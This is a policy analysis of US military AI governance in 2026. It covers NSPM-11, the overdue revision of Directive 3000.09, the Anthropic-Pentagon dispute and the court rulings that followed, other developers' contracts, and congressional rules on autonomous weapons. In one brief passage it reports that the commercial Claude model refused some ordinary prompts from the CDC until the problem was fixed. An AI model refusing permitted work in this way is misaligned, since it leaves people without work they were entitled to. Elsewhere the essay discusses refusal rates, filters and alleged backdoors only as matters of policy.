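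Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't mention usage policies. But one law firm is advising contractors this way, and a company may follow that advice and give up its restrictions without waiting to see whether an agency interprets the memorandum the same way.

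Agency heads who grant a waiver must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. Breaking Defense points out that such a waiver could cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using while the Pentagon shunned the company. The government can therefore keep buying a company's best model while treating the company as an unacceptable supplier.

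Trump bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal and executive officials often decide what counts as authorised. But an official who refuses an order to carry out such surveillance can cite the president's ban.

Under NSPM-11, the obligations for which commanders remain accountable concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum mentions foreign civilians only in its introduction, which says that precise operations can spare them. The law of war still binds commanders through the general requirement to follow applicable law, and Directive 3000.09 mentions it expressly. But NSPM-11 would not make anyone newly accountable for a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

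The definition of "controllability" is also undemanding. It means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A headquarters that let a program run, noticed a bad strike and then adjusted the settings would arguably satisfy it.

Analysts disagree about whether NSPM-11 moves US policy toward caution or speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, cites the surveillance ban and the requirement for rigorous testing as signs of a more careful administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the memorandum marks a decisive shift toward speed. They differ mostly because they compare it with different earlier policies. Klare compares it with Trump's own 2025 orders, which aimed to clear away regulation and were looser than NSPM-11, while Small Wars Journal compares it with the stricter Biden memorandum that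 it replaced.

### The overdue directive

The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a text without releasing it. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the public may still not find out. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release, so keeping its successor secret would be a serious loss of transparency, even if the new rules were stricter.

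Trump wants any update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and to follow the rest of NSPM-11. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* connects the update to the January order, which implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. But Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried, because the military will want weapons that work reliably. That is a reason to expect tests and off switches, but it doesn't suggest that an update would protect civilians from weapons that do work reliably.

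The annual review that Trump ordered may have a more lasting effect than the first rewrite. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date in six months. That is the best argument for governing it by order, since a law written for the AI of 2023 would fit today's systems badly and Congress might take years to amend it. But an annual review also gives every administration a routine occasion to remove a limit it finds inconvenient, without having to explain to voters why it reopened the question.

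### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth is also changing who manages these weapons. In July he issued a memo creating a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, on the same level as Central Command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up its own component of it (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

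In a memo of 30 November, the leaders of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command project promised to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, runs the project and reports directly to Hegseth.

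Vincent reports that Congress must authorise any new combatant command, and the project's leaders plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress before the end of the year. But they also wrote that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If Congress refused to create the command, Hegseth could still assign some of its work to the same people.

The command would put more pressure on the people who apply the rules about human judgment, though the rules themselves wouldn't change, since Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands too. West and his deputy describe the mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A four-star general with that mission would have good reason to complain when a senior review takes six months, and no general of equal rank has the job of slowing things down. But responsibility for drones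 is now divided among the services, and a single commander would be easier to hold to account when a drone attacks the wrong people.

The directive assigns specific design and testing duties to the service secretaries, the defence agencies and the head of Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. If the new command gets similar buying powers, the Pentagon should add it to that list.

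### A legal use that a developer forbids

A hypothetical case shows what the any-lawful-use clause changes. An army unit wants to build a commercial AI model into the software of a drone swarm, which would search a stretch of empty desert for two hours and attack any enemy tank it found. The unit's lawyers conclude that this is legal. The developer's usage policy forbids putting the model in weapons that choose their own targets, which is one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow in early 2026.

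Without the clause, the unit needs the developer's consent. The developer could refuse, or agree on condition that it sees the test results. If it refuses, the army can still build the swarm with another company's model, so the developer can block only the use of its own.

If the contract includes the clause, it gives the developer no grounds to object. The unit must still test the swarm, pass the senior review twice and get a commander's order. These are real checks, but they all take place inside the Pentagon, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the review in an emergency. If the developer disabled its model in response, it would be doing what NSPM-11 is meant to prevent.

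The clause makes a bigger difference to the program in the officer's command post. Suppose the developer's policy requires the screen to show the evidence for each proposed target and gives the officer at least two minutes to review it. The law of war sets no such minimum. Once the contract allows any lawful use, the two-minute minimum no longer applies, and no senior review replaces it because the program isn't a weapon. Only the duty to take care in attack and whatever the commander chooses to order still apply. So the clause removes the most protection where the directive offers none, which is also where American forces used AI models in Iran.

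Usage policies were never a strong protection, though, because a developer can rarely see what officers do on a classified network. Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike, and a company that doesn't know this can hardly tell whether anyone is following a two-minute rule.

### Is "lawful" enough?

The Pentagon defends the clause by arguing that legality is the right limit and that the military is responsible for observing it. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". In the White House fact sheet, that chain runs from the American people through their elected president to the soldier.

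This argument is strong on practical grounds. With eight AI companies on its classified networks, the Pentagon could face eight usage policies, and any of them might change at short notice. While missiles are in the air, an officer can't look up which model drafted a plan and what its maker currently permits. The law is the same for every system, and officers already train in it.

But the executive usually decides for itself what the law allows, often in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a reading of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved but the public knew nothing about. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. The people running it could have called it lawful until 2015, when a federal appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised it.

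There are even fewer ways to discover such a mistake in military AI. Hegseth attached a classified annex to the January memorandum, and Trump ordered another for NSPM-11. Foreign families rarely get a hearing in an American court, and officials won't discuss which weapons they have reviewed. Suppliers could tell Congress what they see, but Trump made that harder on 20 November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, he ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

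Even an honest and public reading of the law would not settle how long an officer must look at a target or whether software may select people, because no law covers either question. The answers come from directives and orders that the executive can rewrite. A company might permit any lawful use of its AI in 2026 because it is reassured by Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon later drops that review, the company's permission will still stand, and it will cover weapons that the company never expected to help build.

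A company's usage policy can be as secret and changeable as a directive, so none of this shows that companies should write the rules instead. The objection to "lawful" as the only limit is an argument for having someone outside the executive check how it reads the law. Courts and legislatures are better placed to do that than a software supplier, but they have to be willing, and the Pentagon ordered the contract clause before knowing whether they would be.

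## What happens when a developer refuses

When Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts include the any-lawful-use clause, Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon under terms that prohibited two uses of Claude. The company refused to change those terms. By the end of February, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and two rivals had agreed to supply the military's classified systems.

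### The terms Anthropic already had

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and from March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025).

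Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. Officers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

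A model's training can restrict its users more directly. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. As far as the court record shows, nobody intended to obstruct the agency.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March.

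Amodei had different reasons for each prohibition. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argues that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, that is because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

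He has no such objection to fully autonomous weapons, which he thinks "may prove critical for our national defense". He considers today's models too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability. Better models would therefore weaken his case against autonomous weapons but strengthen his case against surveillance.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who had the authority to set the limits, not how strict the limits should be. An exception for something the Pentagon never planned to do would not restrict its operations, but it would set a precedent for other suppliers.

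On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

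Amodei pointed out that one threat implied Claude was dangerous and the other implied it was essential. The threats were still consistent as bargaining tactics, because either would penalize Anthropic for refusing. Earlier that month, a senior official had told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Scientific American. On 26 February, Amodei refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

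### The government's response

More than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company had tried to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

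A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers security, which can bar it from defence contracts. Amodei says the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was much narrower than his post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company told customers that contractors could still use Claude for anything outside their Pentagon contracts.

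Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that its terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", that it wanted to approve operational decisions, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

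### What the other developers signed

By 23 February, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, for any lawful purpose, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems. OpenAI signed a deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "definitely rushed".

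Google followed with its own Pentagon agreement in late April. By 1 May, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI had also signed, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). Democratic senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon appeared to be using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic.

The public can see very little of these contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The pages explain in some detail how the companies would help the military, such as by letting OpenAI's engineers work inside combatant commands. But officials blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract for classified networks. By September the government had not released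 Google's or xAI's equivalent contracts, although the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) had asked for xAI's in March.

The table therefore relies on wording that OpenAI chose to publish, press reports about Google, and a single phrase for xAI.

| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many national security uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
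| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Not intended for" them without appropriate human oversight | Not released |
| Surveillance of Americans | Forbidden if it is mass surveillance | Forbidden if it is intentional | "Not intended for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not released |
| Technical control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs its own filters | Google adjusts its settings when the government asks | Not released |

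OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's objections to the two uses, but their contracts restrict the Pentagon less than that suggests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines, but the contract forbids this only where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any weapon, so the clause may add little to what the Pentagon already forbids itself.

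On 2 March OpenAI announced that it had obtained stronger wording on surveillance. The addition forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data the government buys, the practice Amodei had singled out. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for analysts to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

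Google's contract covers more uses than the other companies' published terms, but its language is weaker. According to The Next Web, the contract states that the system "is not intended for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, among whose tasks it lists target selection, and that nobody should use it for either purpose unless people oversee it appropriately. The mention of target selection might cover a program like the one in the officer's command post, which the other companies' terms don't address. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon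 strike deal* (2026).

### Who can enforce these terms

A company can enforce a contractual prohibition only if it discovers a breach and is willing to act. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But a company that did so during a war would risk the same treatment as Anthropic. The people under surveillance aren't parties to the contract, so they probably couldn't enforce it.

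Filters are more practical because they can act on a request immediately. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, with software it can update to detect forbidden uses, and says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board. This is plausible for a drone under heavy jamming, which could not rely on a link to a data centre, but less convincing for headquarters software that sends instructions to many drones.

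Filters also check only what an officer types. A request to list the vehicles near a bridge could come from someone planning a rescue or an airstrike. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months later, directs agencies to prevent suppliers from materially altering systems without approval. If officials apply it to OpenAI's filters, the company might need the Pentagon's consent to tighten them.

A developer can also train a model to refuse. One of the released documents called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon says only that no active contract contains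 it.

If OpenAI's account is right, it privately refused a Pentagon demand and got its way. This suggests that a developer can bargain successfully over a single clause when neither side has made the dispute public, though outsiders can't tell what OpenAI accepted in return.

OpenAI also says its contract preserves today's standards even if the government later changes its laws and policies. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law support the opposite conclusion. The published wording gives a date for Directive 3000.09 when discussing testing, but no date for the law and policy on human control. This could soon matter, because the Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting the directive.

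### The ruling for Anthropic in California

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocked the government's actions while the case continued. According to Chambers, Lin found that Anthropic was likely to win on all three legal theories the court considered. But the order did not force the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic, and it left officials free to take "any lawful action" that had been open to them before Trump's post, as WFMD quotes it.

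On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial. The court held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also held that Hegseth's designation broke the law he cited, a 2010 statute about the risk that an "adversary may sabotage" a national security system.

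The government's case had weakened by then. Michael's memo had described Claude as a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. They had considered using the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

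MeriTalk reported that Lin rejected a further claim about the separation of powers, and that the Pentagon could still lawfully choose another supplier. The ruling protects a company that criticises the Pentagon, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to accept the company's usage policy.

### The ruling against it in Washington

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, three judges there declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

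On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had not exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

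The two rulings concern different laws, so one does not automatically cancel the other. The 2010 law describes sabotage by an adversary, while the 2018 law describes sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so it may be easier to apply to an American company. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling struck down the broader measures, including Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

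On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

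The outcome matters to every supplier because it affects how much a refusal could cost. Many companies could afford to refuse if they lost only the contract they declined. But Anthropic told the court that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, and few smaller companies could survive a loss on that scale.

### When a refusal changes what an army does

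The army needs only one supplier to say yes, whereas in Geneva one state's objection can block a rule that the other 127 want. Suppose eight companies could each provide what the army wants, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight refuse is only 17%.

Real companies watch one another, so a firm may find it easier to refuse after a rival has, but it also sees how much business it could gain by accepting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all oppose domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, at least in public. If all three had insisted on the same wording, the Pentagon would have had to accept it or rely on xAI and weaker models. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with its own wording within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the same terms and told officials that Anthropic should not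 be designated a risk, but its signing had already removed much of the pressure on them to compromise.

A refusal has more effect if the model is hard to replace. Anthropic's position was strongest before 23 February, when the military had no comparable model on its classified systems. Even then, the Pentagon preferred replacing Claude during a war to accepting two exceptions for things it said it didn't want to do. By September it was preparing to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

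Being hard to replace also puts the company at risk, because the government is most likely to use the Defense Production Act against a supplier it cannot do without. The same dependence had a milder effect when the National Security Agency's use of Mythos brought Anthropic back into some government work, but that doesn't show that officials had accepted the company's limits.

A refusal can also matter by changing law or opinion. After the break, users pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI published its contract terms under pressure, according to The Decoder. Two days later, OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance, the clearest change in military contract terms that followed Anthropic's refusal.

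The dispute also reached Congress, where by July a defence bill contained language against designating American companies as supply-chain risks for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a hearing in Lin's court.

There is much less evidence that the refusal changed anything on the battlefield. American forces still used Claude in the Iran war, which began the day after Trump's post. Nobody outside the government can say whether the Pentagon would have used Claude in an autonomous weapon without the refusal.

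### Google and Project Maven

Google had a similar dispute eight years earlier, but its own employees started it. In 2017 the company began helping Project Maven recognise objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking it to leave the business of war, and roughly a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, though it said it would continue other work with the military.

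Google's employees had unusual leverage because skilled AI researchers were scarce, rivals were eager to hire them, and the contract was tiny by Google's standards. They changed what the company did for several years. But they did not stop Maven, because Palantir and other firms took over the work, and it grew into the system that American officers used in Iran.

The protest may also have had some influence on the Pentagon, which in 2018 asked an advisory board to draft the ethical principles for AI that it adopted two years later. Officials wanted to regain the trust of technology companies, but they had other reasons to write principles, so it is hard to say how much the protest contributed.

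In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. No law had made the pledge binding, so the company was free to drop it. This is a serious weakness of private limits, because a developer's refusal may end when its managers, its competitors or the political climate change.

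Employees tried again in April 2026, when more than 580 signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified work. Google confirmed the Pentagon deal a day later. The 2026 letter had about a seventh as many signatures as the 2018 letter, which had longer to circulate. Protest had also become riskier. Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and by 2026 most leading competitors also did military work, which limited the options of an engineer who resigned over it.

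The change happened because a public quarrel with the government was now likely to do a company more harm, as Anthropic had just discovered. The money at stake doesn't explain it, since the $200 million ceiling on Google's 2025 contract was less than a tenth of one per cent of its parent company's annual revenue, and Google could easily have given up the work.

Pressure inside Google still had some effect. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But it was willing to sell a general model for any lawful purpose, which gives it much less say over whether someone else puts the model in a weapon.

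In March, workers from OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in the Washington case. Retired senior officers and former heads of the military services did so too, so the support did not come only from people who distrust the armed forces.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth appealed to democracy, writing that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". If a company can forbid a lawful operation, voters who disagree cannot remove its managers. People who like Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to help defend an ally.

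Thayer (2026) adds a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank close to Trump. It says that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Musk's satellite service, Starlink, is an example. In 2022, while Ukraine was fighting for its survival, Musk declined its request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private citizen in another country decided where Ukraine's drones could go.

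Michael accused Anthropic of wanting similar power. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because no commander should have to wait for a supplier's approval. A fixed prohibition is safer because planners know about it beforehand and can plan to use something else.

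But there is little evidence that Anthropic's limits endangered any operation. Amodei said that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had never held back the military's use of Claude. Scharre, writing for CNAS, argues that the real obstacles to adopting AI are bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethics policies. The Pentagon also accepted a contract under which OpenAI, by its own account, can monitor and filter requests. That gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, so fear of a supplier's interference can't be the whole reason the Pentagon treated the two companies differently.

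Anthropic's defenders can also distinguish declining to sell from controlling what a customer does afterwards. A company that declines leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or build its own system. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its suppliers. If the need is desperate, the government can try to use the Defense Production Act, which elected legislators passed and courts can interpret.

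A refusal can also check an executive that often interprets the law in secret. After the September 2001 attacks, the telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order, while other large companies cooperated. The 2015 ruling against the later phone-records programme suggests that Qwest's doubts were reasonable. But its refusal protected only its own customers, and the public learned of it years later. Anthropic refused openly, so journalists, judges and members of Congress could examine the dispute.

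Some critics of the Pentagon are still uneasy about relying on companies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". Anthropic's limits support that concern, because they did not cover software that proposes targets.

The argument over authority is hardest to settle when a refusal would do the most good. If an army has eight suppliers, one company's refusal takes little power from elected officials but also protects few people. If only one company has an adequate model, its refusal could stop a dangerous use, but its executives would then hold something close to the veto that Hegseth feared. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by writing a limit that binds the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model. Amodei's complaint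 that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance amounts to a request for legislation.

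## What legislatures and public opinion can enforce

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put rules on autonomous weapons into US law. Congress had until then left such rules mostly to the Pentagon. The committee added the new rules to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy and authorises spending. Congress had not passed the final act by 8 December.

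### What a statute adds

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive alone, but repealing a statute takes majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

The rules on interrogation are a good precedent for military AI. In 2009 President Obama ordered every agency to keep to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual, which excludes torture. His successor could have revoked that order in a day. In 2015 Congress put the rule into the annual defence act and added that no future edition of the manual could allow the use or threat of force. Trump took office in 2017 saying that waterboarding worked, but the law stayed in place and the CIA did not resume waterboarding. His defence secretary also opposed torture, so the statute may not be the only reason.

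Congress can also attach conditions to money. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), in the draft that the committee sent to the full Senate, would bar the Pentagon from spending money to cut its forces in South Korea below 28,500 until 60 days after the defence secretary had certified that the cut was in the national interest. Congress could similarly withhold a targeting program's budget until an independent office had tested the program. The bill already includes a similar condition for software, which would withhold some funds until the Pentagon reports on and revises how it runs the Software Acquisition Pathway, the buying process in which Lugo and Davis found little explicit support for human oversight.

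Legislatures can stop a war by cutting off its funding, though often late. In 1973 Congress barred spending on combat in Cambodia after 15 August, and American bombing ended that day. The bombing had begun more than four years earlier, at first in secret and with falsified records. Officials can also look for money elsewhere. After Congress stopped funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, members of President Reagan's staff funded them partly with proceeds from secret arms sales to Iran.

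### What Congress already requires

On autonomous weapons, Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the small additions Congress has made each year. Under the act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver of the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The unclassified notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. If officials later extend the waiver, they don't have to send another notice.

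The same act orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A memo-writing chatbot used by thousands of clerks would qualify, but a program that proposes targets to an officer in a command post might not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also worry about the timetable, since developers release new models many times a year.

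Outsiders can't always tell whether officials have met a statutory deadline. The act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026 but gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Three months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the committee existed.

Existing law on nuclear weapons is also weaker than it may sound. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but it sets no penalty for violating that policy.

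### The Senate committee's rules

The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The bill makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

The table draws on Arms Control Today's account of the committee's text. The last column is an inference.

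| Rule | What it would add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The directive's phrase becomes law | How much judgment is enough |
| Operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control | A legal duty to build in these functions | How long operators have to use them |
| Systems keep records of target selection data and logic | Evidence for an investigation | Who outside the Pentagon can read it |
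| The Pentagon's operational test office checks systems in realistic conditions | A review by people who aren't buying the weapon | Whether the office has enough staff |
| A repository collects failures and near misses | A way to spot repeated faults | Whether units report their own mistakes |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A clear prohibition | AI that issues warnings or helps pick nuclear targets |

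The rule on records is probably the most useful, because after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could see what the software had recommended and which data it had used. The testing rule's weakness is that it would give more work to the test office, whose funding the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds. Congress would also have to restore that money.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would also ban using these technologies to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Anthropic refused to give way on these two subjects. But the bill's ban on lethal force is much looser than Anthropic's, since the Pentagon would still decide how much human judgment is appropriate.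 Arms Control Today adds that the surveillance language is less specific than that in other Democratic proposals.

The requirement that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that it would effectively override Trump's June memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain", but this overstates its effect. A statute would stop the Pentagon from deleting the words about human judgment when it rewrites its directive, but those words already allow weapons that choose their own targets, so Congress would be making a vague standard permanent. In the interrogation law, Congress set a minimum that later editions of the manual couldn't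 go below, but Kelly's phrase sets no such minimum.

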